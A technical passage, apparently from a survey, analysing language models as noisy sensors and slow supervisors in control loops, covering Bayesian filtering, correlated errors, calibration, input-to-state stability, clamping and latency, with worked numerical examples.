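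If deviations instead shrink by 10% a step, starts at 1 and 2 both produce the label NORMAL forever, as does every other start at or below 3. The plant is less observable than before, but this does little harm because the two temperatures converge to the target and therefore to each other. For linear systems, engineers call this weaker property detectability, meaning that any part of the state that can't be recovered from the outputs decays to zero on its own.

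*Noise as a resource* (2018) proposes two remedies: adding sensors or moving the thresholds back and forth. A command can have a similar effect by moving the temperature past a threshold. Suppose the controller applies COOL once after the first HIGH at minute 12 and then holds. By minute 15, the run that started at 1.0 has reached 2.97 and reads NORMAL, while the run that started at 1.05 has reached 3.18 and reads HIGH. The commands therefore affect what can be inferred from the labels, which is not true of a linear system with full readings.

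Fan and Tarraf suggest the more modest aim of predicting the next label instead of recovering the state. In the shrinking plant, every starting value between −10 and 10 gives NORMAL from minute 12 onwards, so prediction becomes perfect even though starting values of 1 and 2 remain indistinguishable. Predicting labels accurately is therefore poor evidence that an estimator has recovered the temperature. In the growing plant with LOW and HIGH labels, there is no fixed time by which even label prediction must become perfect. A starting value of exactly zero gives NORMAL forever, but a starting value of 0.001 switches to HIGH after 85 minutes.

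### When labels contain random errors

A language model may give different labels for the same temperature. Two runs from the same state can then produce different records, so a difference between records no longer proves that the states differed. Massiani and colleagues instead define two initial states as distinguishable if they give different probability distributions over output sequences.

Suppose the model swaps HIGH and NORMAL 10% of the time, independently each minute and at every temperature. The starts at 1.0 and 1.2 remain distinguishable because their label distributions still differ, but only the labels at steps 10 and 11 help tell them apart. Both labels are wrong in 1% of runs, and they contradict each other in another 18%. At a swap rate of 50%, the labels no longer depend on temperature, so no two starts are distinguishable. The new definition describes what an engineer could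 learn by repeating the run many times, but a controller has only the current run.

Errors that depend on the temperature can add information. In the shrinking plant, suppose the model wrongly reports HIGH 5% of the time at 1 degree and 20% of the time at 2 degrees. Perfect labels could not distinguish those two starts, but with these errors their label distributions differ. *MAP moving horizon state estimation with binary measurements* (Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues, 2018) gives a numerical case with many identical threshold sensors. If their noise is normally distributed and 70% of them read "above", the quantity is 0.525 standard deviations above the threshold. Noiseless sensors would all agree and show only which side of the threshold it is on.

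This works only if we know how the error rate varies with temperature. The theory of Massiani and colleagues also assumes that the noise is independent of past states. This assumption fails if the prompt contains earlier labels, because a run of NORMAL labels may make another NORMAL more likely.

Their practical test needs no equations for the plant or the sensor. An engineer runs the system repeatedly from two starting states and compares the two sets of outputs with a statistical test. In the simulated system whose sensor reads only a difference, 30 runs from each point of a grid were enough to correctly identify every state indistinguishable from a reference point. The same procedure could show which temperatures a language model's labels distinguish, if the engineer can restart the plant, or a good simulation of it, many times. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding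 one, because a small difference between the output distributions may take far more than 30 runs to detect.

### What a written explanation adds

A model can accompany each label with a paragraph of reasons. If the paragraph depends on the plant only through the label, the probability of the whole output is

P(label, text | x) = P(label | x) × P(text | label)

The second factor does not contain x, so two states with the same label probabilities also have the same joint probabilities for label and text. The paragraph therefore adds no observability, however fluent or detailed it is.

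For example, suppose the prompt contains only a temperature, and the model answers HIGH and adds that the coolant flow has probably fallen. The temperature was its only information about the flow, so at a given temperature it would be equally likely to write this whether or not the flow had fallen. If the prompt also contained an operator's note about a rattling pump, an explanation that mentioned the pump would give information that the label omits. An engineer can test whether the text adds information by changing the plant's state in ways that keep the label the same and seeing whether the text changes with the state. This test is useful because Baherwani and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning justified an answer it had already reached.

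An explanation that only repeats the thermometer reading also adds observability, because the label is HIGH at both 3.2 and 4.5 degrees. But the software could log the reading directly and avoid the risk that the model copies it wrongly.

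## State estimation with a language model as the sensor

Labels that cannot identify the state exactly can still change how likely each state is. A Bayesian filter keeps track of this. It maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the plant, and revises it in a cycle of two steps. The prediction step uses the dynamic model to carry the belief forward to the next moment. The update step multiplies each state's probability by its likelihood, the probability that this state would produce the observation that has just arrived, and rescales the results to add up to one:

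new belief in x ∝ P(observation | x) × predicted belief in x

The Kalman filter does this with just an estimate and a variance. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) lists its assumptions: a linear plant, normally distributed noise, an equation relating the measurement to the state, and a known covariance for the measurement noise (for a single thermometer, just a variance). Suppose the reactor's estimated deviation is 2.0 degrees with a variance of 0.04, the controller holds, and the disturbance has a variance of 0.01. The prediction is 1.1 × 2.0 = 2.2, with a variance of 1.21 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.058. A thermometer with an error variance of 0.0625 then reads 2.6. The filter moves the estimate 0.058/(0.058 + 0.0625), or 48%, of the way to the reading, which gives 2.39.

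If a language model answers "HIGH", the filter has no number to compare with its prediction of 2.2 degrees. Even if the model answers "2.6 degrees", the variance of its errors is unknown, and that variance determines whether the filter moves its estimate 5% or 95% of the way from 2.2 to 2.6.

### Measured error rates as the likelihood

The general filter needs only P(label | state), which engineers can measure by running the model on test cases whose true condition they know and counting how often it gives each label in each condition. The resulting confusion matrix is also the starting point for computing failure probabilities. In *Markov Decision Processes with Noisy State Observation*, Afsharrad and Lall (2023) combine such a matrix with known plant transitions to update a belief about the state.

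Suppose a pump has a 1% probability of a fault, and a language model reads its log and reports FAULT or OK. In tests, it reported 90% of real faults and raised a false alarm on 10% of healthy pumps. After one FAULT report, the probability of a fault is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%

The figure is low because healthy pumps are so common that false alarms outnumber correct fault reports by eleven to one. Each independent fault report multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, a second report raises the probability to 45% and a third to 88%.

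The prediction step accounts for changes that may happen between reports. If a healthy pump has a 0.5% chance of failing each hour and never repairs itself, the 8.3% probability that it has failed after one report rises to 8.8% an hour later. An OK report then divides the odds of failure by 9, which lowers the probability to 1.1%.

Now suppose that the three FAULT reports all come from the same log, and that the model misreads the same line each time. After the first report, the other two are certain to match it whether or not the pump has a fault, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 8.3%. A filter that multiplied the odds by 9 for each report would still give 88%.

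The filter can multiply the likelihoods only if the reports are conditionally independent:

P(L₁, L₂, L₃ | x) = P(L₁ | x) × P(L₂ | x) × P(L₃ | x)

Under this assumption, the reports can agree because they describe the same pump, but for a pump in a given condition, an error in one report must not make an error in another more likely. Even slight violations can make the combined reports much weaker evidence. Suppose one healthy log in a hundred produces a false alarm on every reading, these logs account for a tenth of the false alarms, and all other errors are independent. Three reports then raise the probability of a fault to only 41%. If five healthy logs in a hundred behave this way, the probability reaches only 13%.

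Repeated answers from real language models share most of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

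N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so 30 answers were worth 1.1. Averaging 30 answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%. Raising the sampling temperature changed the error by about 1% at most, and three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error as it was.

For any single question, though, the errors around the model's average answer were uncorrelated. A model's repeated readings of the same pump log might likewise be independent given the log, but the filter requires them to be independent given the pump's condition. Taking the most frequent of ten answers, as the Yokohama air-conditioning system did, therefore removes random variation but not a mistake that the prompt causes every time.

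Using different models helps less than expected, because they often make the same errors. In the same data, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them provide only as much information as 1.65 independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. None of these tasks is fault detection, and Fortuna and Bertalanič's models had at most 72 billion parameters. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so better models may not solve the problem. It is safer to count sources of evidence than reports. One log is one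 observation, however many times a model reads it, while a vibration record and a bearing temperature are closer to two.

Engineers do not always know the true condition of their test cases. Afsharrad and Lall show that they can sometimes still recover the confusion matrix by repeating one command until the plant's mix of states settles and then recording which labels follow which. With two states, this gives a unique answer only if two commands lead to different long-run mixes. In their counterexample, both commands leave the plant in each state half the time, and the data fit two matrices equally well, one with the two states swapped. Operators cannot command a pump to develop a fault, so tests with deliberately introduced or simulated faults are usually more practical.

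### Water levels from sentences

In the canal study, Miyoshi and colleagues had to turn a sentence into a likelihood. They assume that an observer perceives the water level with some error, sorts it into one of five bands and then writes a sentence that depends only on the band. The band is a quantised label q between the state x and the sentence s, so

P(s | x) = Σ P(s | q) × P(q | x), summed over the five bands

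The second factor is easy to compute from the size of the observer's error. The first would require a probability for every possible sentence. A classifier gives the reverse, P(q | s), and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If all bands are equally likely beforehand, the result is

P(s | x) ∝ Σ P(q | s) × P(q | x)

The assumption of equal bands suits the training data, which contains about the same number of sentences at every level. A classifier trained on posts written mainly during floods would need a correction.

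Their Language-Aided Particle Filter represents the belief by 1,000 particles, each a guess at the full state of the canal. At every time step it does the following:

1. Move each particle forward with the canal model, adding a random disturbance.
2. Convert the new sentence into five band probabilities.
3. Weight each particle by the formula above.
4. Draw a new set of 1,000 particles with those weights, so that likely guesses multiply and unlikely ones disappear.

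In an example with levels from 0 to 5, the observer's error has a standard deviation of 1. If a sentence yields probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the top three bands, a particle at level 4.5 gets a weight of 0.49 and one at 2.5 gets 0.15. The lower particle becomes about a third as likely as the higher one but is not eliminated, which is reasonable after one vague remark.

To collect the sentences, the researchers asked people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to imagine posting about a river at a given level, from empty to full in steps of 2%. This produced 2,454 pairs of levels and sentences, of which they kept 289 to use as the observer's reports in the simulation. The observer saw only the first of the canal's five locations.

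Over 1,000 trials, the canal model alone had a mean squared error of 0.73. Adding the sentences reduced it to 0.49. An alternative method, which converted each sentence into a single water level and treated that as an ordinary sensor reading, had an error of 0.52. The band probabilities therefore added little on familiar language.

The band probabilities mattered more when the observer used dialect absent from the training data, which happened whenever the perceived level was close to zero. The error of the particle filter with band probabilities rose only to 0.53, but the single-number method's error rose to 0.75, no better than ignoring the observer. For one dialect sentence, the classifier spread its probability over all five bands, with 0.34 on the lowest. The single-number method converted the same sentence to a level of 2.45, about half full, and gave it the same noise variance as any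 other reading.

The result is encouraging but comes from favourable conditions. The filter had the exact equations of the simulated canal, and people may describe an imagined river differently from one they are standing beside. The method combines several observers by multiplying their likelihoods, which treats their reports as independent and would fail if farmers repeated what they had read in one another's posts.

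In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) measured the likelihood more directly. They asked 56 people whether phrases such as "near" or "in front of" fitted points marked on maps, then trained a network to predict the share of yes answers. The language model, Llama 2 7B, only extracted the phrase and the landmark from each sentence, with 97.7% accuracy. In 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag, a robot that combined its camera with a person's remarks needed 1,054 steps on average, compared with 2,021 with the camera alone. The robot always headed for the most probable location, so its belief about where the bag was affected what it saw next.

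### What overconfidence does to a filter

A sensor is calibrated if its errors are as large as it claims. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*, tested this for remarks such as "I left my backpack on the table", which each predictor turned into an estimated position μ with a covariance Σ. Their measure, ANEES (average normalised estimation error squared), is the average of

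(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where y is the true position. In one dimension, this is the squared error divided by the claimed variance. In three dimensions, a calibrated predictor scores 3, and a higher score means overconfidence.

A predictor based on GPT-5.2 scored 72 even when it was told which piece of furniture the speaker meant, which corresponds to errors about five times as large as claimed. It scored 172 in a second set of scenes. A few very large errors account for most of these averages. The prompt may also have contributed, since it suggested a spread of only 0.05 to 0.2 metres for words like "on", which is less than the width of most tables. Rescaling the claimed uncertainties on a calibration set lowered the first score to 4.2, but the score remained between 8 and 10 in the second set, which came from buildings outside the calibration data. A small network that the researchers trained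 for the task scored 1.8 and 3.4.

They then combined each predictor with a robot's camera in one belief map. They measured information gain in nats, as the natural logarithm of the probability at the true location divided by the probability under a uniform guess. A gain of −0.60 means the true location had 55% of the uniform probability, and −6.22 means it had about one five-hundredth.

| Language reading added to the camera | Gain when the camera saw the target (44 runs) | Probability on the target (same runs) | Gain when it never did (10 runs) |
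|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 0.6% | −5.20 |
| Language model, position in one step | −6.22 | 9.5% | −1.15 |
| Language model, furniture first | −1.85 | 13.0% | −2.93 |
| Vision-language model, furniture first | −2.26 | 4.6% | −4.89 |
| Trained sensor model | +3.77 | 22.3% | +1.65 |

When the camera saw the target, all three foundation-model predictors produced a lower gain than vision alone, while the trained sensor model improved it. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have done better to ignore language than to use those three, but this is too broad. In the ten runs where the camera never saw the target, all three beat vision alone, though ten runs are few. They also put more probability on the target on average, because they were often roughly right. Their gain was low because in 39% to 52% of the runs with a visible target, they ended with less probability on the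 target than a uniform guess, sometimes by a huge factor. Vision alone did so in 80% of runs, but by a smaller factor on average. Frequent rough hits may be useful for deciding where to look first, but a controller that treats its belief as fact would suffer more from the confident misses.

The robot followed a prerecorded route in this test, so the belief never affected its movements. The results therefore concern only estimation, although the researchers describe the test as closed-loop.

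A single overconfident reading can distort the reactor's temperature estimate. Suppose the filter correctly predicts 2.2 degrees, but a language model misreads an operator's note as 5.0, and the engineer has entered a standard deviation of 0.05 for such readings. The estimate jumps to 4.9, and its variance falls to 0.0024. Because this variance is far smaller than the thermometer's, the filter gives the next thermometer reading a weight of only 17%. After five accurate thermometer readings, the estimate is still 0.7 degrees too high. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees for the language model's readings, the note would have moved the estimate by only 0.02 degrees.

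This filter recovers because the disturbance adds a little uncertainty at every prediction. A backpack that nobody moves has no disturbance, so the filter's belief about it can stay wrong for much longer. A particle filter can lose all its particles near the true state, and resampling can only copy the particles that remain. In any Bayesian filter, a state with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence, unless the prediction step can lead back to it. Engineers can guard against this by setting a minimum likelihood for every state, but the filter then learns more slowly from good readings.

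### Beliefs from pretrained perception

Training a sensor model requires data for its particular task, so some researchers start from the probabilities that a general model already computes. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, ask a vision-language model questions such as "Is the top shelf clear?" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". They correct these probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the model's confidence to how often it was right on held-out examples. They then multiply the probabilities of the separate facts to get the probability of each state, discard impossible states, such as those with an object in two places, and collect the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level.

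The sets of possible states built from GPT-4.1's answers were meant to contain the true state 90% of the time. They did so in 93% of block-stacking scenes, 84% of simulated household scenes and 81% of grocery scenes, while the single most likely state was correct in 79%, 52% and 29% respectively. With the smallest open model tested, the sets contained the true state in only 44% of block-stacking scenes, so Platt scaling on individual facts did not guarantee 90% coverage for the combined sets. Planning for every state in a set, where a plan existed, still raised the success rate on the grocery task from 71% to 80%.

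Their method also assumes that different facts in one image are independent. To test this, Azran and Keren simulated a shared cause of error, such as bad lighting, that corrupted several facts at once. The claimed and true probabilities of the sets differed by at most 4.4 percentage points, and the main harm was that the sets were up to 4.6 times larger than necessary. The shared error did much less damage than in the pump example, probably because the method reads each fact once and so never counts the same evidence twice. The simulation gave the method the exact probability of each fact, which no real model would provide.

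A language model could instead update the belief itself. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a Bayesian filter for a robot that searches a simulated house. GPT-4o supplied useful starting probabilities, for instance that a toaster is probably in the kitchen. When objects were placed at random to make such common sense unreliable, the robot always completed the task with Bayesian updates, but failed in three of five trials with GPT-4o's updates. Five trials are weak evidence, but a Bayesian update is simple arithmetic, so there is little reason to give it to a language model.

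### Calibration in use and the plant model

The likelihood must describe how the model behaves in the conditions where it will be used. If the false-alarm rate in the pump example were 20% in use instead of the 10% measured in tests, three independent reports would justify a probability of 48%, not 88%. Unfamiliar dialect and new buildings both had this kind of effect, and a supplier's update to the model could too.

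Measuring the rates on ordinary operating data is slow because faults are rare. At a fault rate of 1%, a thousand logs contain about ten faults. If the model catches nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to nearly 100%. Introducing faults deliberately gives more useful cases if they resemble real ones.

The approach also needs a plant model for the prediction step, so a language model can replace a sensor but not the equations of the plant. In the canal, the observer saw one of five locations, and a remark about it improved the estimates downstream only because the canal model described how the water flows. Kim and colleagues could omit the prediction step because the objects in their house stayed where they were, and the beliefs in Azran and Keren's work don't need it because they describe a single moment. The reactor does need it because its temperature keeps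 changing between labels.

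## Stability when the model's error is treated as a bounded disturbance

Stability is a property of the whole loop. Even with an accurate state estimate, the commands can push the plant the wrong way. The standard definition of stability is Aleksandr Lyapunov's. The target x = 0 is stable if, for every distance R > 0, there is a distance r > 0 such that an undisturbed plant that starts within r of the target always stays within R of it. If the plant also returns to the target, the target is asymptotically stable.

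To prove asymptotic stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < 0 whenever x(k) ≠ 0

When the rule u = −0.6x controls the undisturbed reactor, the function V = x² falls to a quarter of its value every minute, which completes the proof.

A disturbance breaks the proof, because it moves a reactor that is exactly on target and so makes V rise. Input-to-state stability is a weaker property that allows for this. In the discrete-time form used by Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, it requires that

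|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w|)

where β fades to zero with time, and γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. The corresponding condition on V lets it rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −κ(|x(k)|) + σ(|w(k)|)

where κ and σ are also increasing functions that start at zero. Under u = −0.6x, the choice V = |x| gives a change of at most −0.5|x| + |w|, so V falls whenever the deviation is more than twice the disturbance. The bound on the state is then 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| plus twice the largest disturbance. More generally, if a loop multiplies deviations by a factor a below 1 at each step, a lasting disturbance can shift the plant by up to 1/(1 − a) times its own size.

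The definition covers every bounded sequence w, whatever its cause or pattern. An engineer who treats a language model's mistakes as part of w needs to know only how large they can get.

### A plant that tolerates any label

Suppose that deviations in a plant shrink by 10% a step without any control:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

A label contributes at most 1 and the disturbance at most 0.2, so a deviation of up to 12 becomes at most 0.9 × 12 + 1 + 0.2 = 12. If |x| starts at or below 12, it therefore stays there for any sequence of labels, even one that is random or chosen by an attacker.

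This bound is useful only if a deviation of 12 degrees is harmless. If the controller always applied HOLD, the disturbance alone could not keep the deviation above 2 degrees, so bad labels can lead to a deviation six times as large as with no controller. A simple rule that applies COOL above 0.5, HEAT below −0.5 and HOLD in between would keep the deviation within 0.75 degrees once it entered that range.

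The argument fails for the reactor, where constant HEAT drives the temperature up without limit. An unstable plant needs a controller that stabilises it, and if nobody can show that the language model does this, something else has to.

### The language model as a slow supervisor

In their survey of September 2026, Du and Chan give that job to a conventional controller κ, which computes commands from the state at a fast, regular rate. The language model only sets its parameters θ, such as a target or a constraint, every few seconds or minutes. Between calls, the software keeps the last value:

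u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)), from call k until the next one

They then split the model's answer into θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error, which represents hallucination. If κ has a Lipschitz bound L with respect to θ, then

|change in the command| ≤ L × |δ|

Transformers have no useful Lipschitz bound, but this step does not need one. L describes the conventional controller, which has a formula that an engineer wrote down. Suppose the reactor has a heater and cooler with continuously variable output, and the controller is u = −0.3x + 0.2r, where r is a target chosen by the model. Then L is 0.2, and the loop becomes

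x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.2r(k) + w(k)

If the inner loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable and δ is bounded, the state is bounded too. According to Du and Chan, the state's bound scales with the size of δ and the time between calls. The time between calls matters because even a perfect answer goes out of date. If the ideal target drifts by up to 0.1 degrees a minute and the model sets a new one every 15 minutes, the old target can be wrong by 1.5 degrees just before the next call.

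Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of calls. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem and concede that δ is "not yet a bounded disturbance".

The Lipschitz step works for targets but can fail for gains, which the survey also lists among the parameters a model may set. If the model chooses θ in u = −θx, an error δ changes the command by |δ| × |x|. This change grows with the deviation x, so no single L works for every state. In the loop above, an error of 0.3 in the target eventually moves the plant by 0.3 degrees, but an error of −0.3 in the gain reduces the gain from 0.3 to zero and brings back the reactor's 10% growth.

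Restricting the model to gains that each work individually isn't enough in general, because changing from one stabilising controller to another can itself destabilise a loop. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, let a new controller take over only when the state is small:

(plant gain) × (controller gain + 1) × |x| ≤ budget

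Here a component's gain is the most by which it can amplify its input. The plant must already be stable or have a basic stabilising controller. With a plant gain of 2, a controller gain of 4 and a budget of 1, the deviation must be at most 0.1. The proof holds even if the new controller performs badly, which is useful if a language model proposed it. But the controller's gain must be known, and Saccani and colleagues use neural networks whose structure guarantees a limit on it.

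A few theorems cover language models in control loops, under strong assumptions. Eslami and Yu prove that a loop stays stable if the combined effects of adaptation, delay and changes of controller or goal add up to less than its stability margin. However, they set the ambiguity of language inputs to zero and acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for a language model. *InstructMPC* (2025) uses a language model to turn human instructions into predictions for a controller that plans several steps ahead. It proves a performance guarantee for linear plants, which is not a limit on how far the state can stray.

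### A bound that holds only most of the time

The weakest premise in the template is the bound on δ. Input-to-state stability uses the largest disturbance that ever occurs, but Du and Chan assume only that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ p(ε)

for some function p. Suppose that p(ε) is 1%, errors are independent and the model sets a target every minute. The probability of at least one error larger than ε is 1 − 0.99^N after N calls, which is 63% after 100 calls and 99.996% after 1,000, or less than 17 hours. If the probability per call were one in a million, it would be only 0.1% after 1,000 calls but 41% after a year.

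A single error larger than ε need not do much harm. In the supervised loop, a target that is 3 degrees too high for one minute raises the plant's temperature by 0.6 degrees, and the effect then fades by 20% a step. But a bound at a single ε doesn't limit how far an error can exceed ε. If the model misplaced a decimal point and wrote 215 °C for 21.5 °C, the next temperature would be 39 degrees too high.

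Culbertson and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally. If the noise is normally distributed, and therefore unbounded, the probability of staying within any fixed distance of the target for K steps falls to zero as K grows. They therefore use a weaker property, input-to-state stability in probability, which requires the inequality to hold for a finite number of steps with a stated probability. Proving it takes a Lyapunov function that decreases on average, apart from an allowance for noise.

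Du and Chan allow for this by describing the inherited guarantee as "practical (or stochastic)". However, their bound on p is not enough for the theorem of Culbertson and colleagues, which also assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, and that large values are rare enough for certain averages to be finite. A model that misreads the same line of a log at every call violates the independence assumption. Du and Chan also allow p to be heavy-tailed, in which case those averages may not be finite.

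### Clamping the target

A clamp, a line of code between the model and the controller, guarantees a bound by replacing any target above 5 with 5 and any target below −5 with −5. Without a disturbance, the supervised loop is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.2r(k), so the next deviation is a weighted average of the present deviation and the target. If the deviation starts between −5 and 5 degrees, it therefore stays in that range, whatever the model writes. With a disturbance of up to 0.2, the limit becomes 6, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 = 6.

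The clamp also makes it possible to bound δ without knowing θ*. If the ideal and applied targets are both between −5 and 5, then |δ| is at most 10 at every call.

The clamp has to be in the software and not just in the prompt, as in the Yokohama office, because a model can ignore its prompt. The actuator also has to be strong enough to deliver the cooling the controller commands. At a deviation of 6 with a target of −5, that is 2.8 degrees a minute, nearly three times as much as COOL provides. If the equipment is too weak, the formula for the loop and the proof no longer hold.

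Clamping reduces the model's authority, so it can't set a target of 8 even if an unusual situation requires one. Widening the clamp restores some authority but raises the worst case. With a clamp at ±c, the guaranteed limit in this loop is c + 1 degrees, so each degree added to c adds a degree to that limit. A clamp also doesn't make the model useful, since a model that always outputs +5 stays within the bound but keeps the plant about five degrees too hot.

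A reference governor is a more flexible alternative. In the classical form described in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026), it moves the applied target g from its previous value towards the requested target r:

g(k) = g(k−1) + λ × (r(k) − g(k−1))

where λ is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which a model of the closed loop predicts no violation. Suppose a different inner loop overshoots each change of target by 20%, and the plant must stay within 5 degrees. A jump from −5 to 5 would peak at 7, so a fixed clamp would have to be no wider than ±3.6. A governor that starts from rest at zero could allow a target of 4.17, wait for the plant to settle, and then allow 4.86. It depends on the accuracy of its predictions, though, and the paper shows that if the prediction model changes during operation, a target that was acceptable a minute ago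 may stop being so.

### Latency as delay

Du and Chan point out that a language model creates much the same problems as an unreliable communication network, for which control theory already has tools. They treat latency as a transmission delay, a failed call as a lost data packet, the choice among tokens as quantisation (rounding to a fixed set of values), and hallucination as a disturbance.

The analogy with delay is the soundest, because a late command has the same effect whether a network or a language model held it up. Suppose the reactor needs COOL, but the label arrives three minutes late and the software applies HOLD in the meantime. With the worst disturbance, a deviation x grows to

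1.1³x + 0.2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²) = 1.331x + 0.662

This must be at most 8 when the cooling starts, so x must be at most about 5.5. For a delay of d minutes, the limit on x is 10/1.1ᵈ − 2, which is 1.9 degrees for a ten-minute delay. For a 17-minute delay the limit is below zero, so even a reactor that starts exactly on target is not guaranteed to recover.

This calculation assumes that another COOL follows every minute after the first, so several calls must run at once. If the software waits for each call to finish before making the next, and applies each COOL for one minute and HOLD for the next two, the limit is only about 1.7 degrees at the start of each COOL.

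In the analysis by Eslami and Yu, delay reduces the decay rate of an energy-like function from a to a − bτ, where a and b are constants of the loop. The total delay τ includes the time for sensing, reasoning and calls to other software, and the stability guarantee requires τ to be less than a/b. Letting a model reason for longer therefore slows the decay, even if its answers improve.

Acting on old information also causes overshoot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two simple rule-based agents on a 5G test system with simulated radio links. One enlarged the share of capacity reserved for urgent traffic, and the other cut total capacity to save energy. Because their measurements lagged behind their actions, the agents could keep adjusting in the same direction after they had done enough. The researchers added a layer of checks, including a minimum wait between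 changes that was longer than the loop's delay. With these checks, the swings in capacity fell from 8.4 to 0.4 units out of 51. The agents were not language models, but the checks don't require a model of how an agent decides.

The bounded-disturbance analogy is weaker when the model's response delay has no known maximum. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that three quarters of requests to a Microsoft service finished in less than a second, but timeouts caused about a quarter of the service's 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. A stability proof needs an upper bound on the delay, so engineers have to set a deadline and treat any later answer as a failed call.

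### Failed calls and tokens

In the Bernoulli model, one of two common models of lost packets in networked control, each packet has the same independent chance of loss. If 1% of calls to a language model failed this way, the probability of ten failures in a row would be one in 10²⁰. But real failures cluster. In the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, the 75th percentile of the time to restore service was about 32 hours in April and 49 in May. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites data from the measurement company Ookla on days when complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. Complaints also depend on how many people use an app, so they are only a rough measure of reliability.

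A Markov model with separate working and failing periods describes such outages better. Du and Chan also mention this model, and with it the analogy holds. However, if failures can last for hours, the plant must be safe without the language model for that long. Du and Chan's rule of keeping the last value of θ is safe in the clamped loop, because the proof allows any target to stay in force indefinitely. But if the reactor with labels starts at the target and gets stuck on COOL, it passes −8 degrees in the seventh minute even without a disturbance, so the rule is unsafe there.

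Software also has to detect when a call has failed. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared providers of the same open models and found that calls can fail with incorrect status codes or empty error messages. If the software accepts such a reply as an answer, the reply is like a corrupted packet.

Treating tokens as quantisation accounts for rounding error, which is at most 0.05 degrees when a target is written to one decimal place. But unlike a quantiser, a language model can output any permitted value, not only the one nearest the intended number.

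### Errors that depend on the plant's state

The analogy between hallucination and a disturbance is the weakest of the analogies, because typical disturbances, such as sunshine warming an office, are unaffected by the controller. A language model receives the plant's state as input, so its errors can depend on that state and, through the plant, on its own earlier errors.

Input-to-state stability covers every error sequence within the bound, including one chosen by an adversary who watches the plant. The limits of 12 and 6 degrees therefore hold for any model whose errors stay within the bound at every state.

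The average and spread of a model's errors do not limit the deviation the way a worst-case bound does. Take the supervised loop without a disturbance, and suppose the ideal target is zero but the model is always wrong by one degree. If the sign of the error is random each minute, most of the errors cancel, and the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.33 degrees. If the error always points away from the target, the deviation approaches 1 degree and stays there. Both models would have the same average error and spread on a test set with equal numbers of hot and cold cases, and the worst-case bound of 1 degree holds for both.

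A bound from testing can also fail because errors can move the plant to states that weren't tested. If engineers test the model only within 2 degrees of the target, they might never see an error above 1 degree. The errors could be larger at 3 degrees from the target, and a disturbance could take the plant there. The bound therefore has to hold at every state that the errors and disturbances together can reach, as it does automatically when a clamp enforces it.

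When errors grow with the deviation, the relevant result is the small-gain theorem. As *Stabilization Learning* states it, two stable systems in a feedback loop are stable together if the product of their gains is less than one. In the supervised loop, the gain from target to deviation is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. If the model's error is at most c times the deviation, the theorem therefore requires c to be less than 1. A model with c = 1.5 that always errs outwards gives

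x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 0.2 × 1.5x(k) = 1.1x(k)

which is the growth rate of the reactor with no controller. Nobody can read c off a language model's weights. With the clamp at ±5, the growth slows once the deviation passes 3.3 degrees, and the deviation approaches 5 degrees without exceeding it.

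## Stability when the model chooses among discrete actions

Clamping can limit a number that is too large, but it doesn't work on labels. The harm from a wrong label depends on what the label controls. If HEAT switches on a heater for a minute, the label is itself the command, and a wrong one pushes the plant the wrong way. A label such as GENTLE or FAST might instead select one of several conventional controllers, each of which can stabilise the plant. A wrong label then selects a working but less suitable controller. Different theorems apply to actuator commands and controller selection, and a precaution that makes one safe can make the other dangerous.

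### Actuator commands and the width of the band

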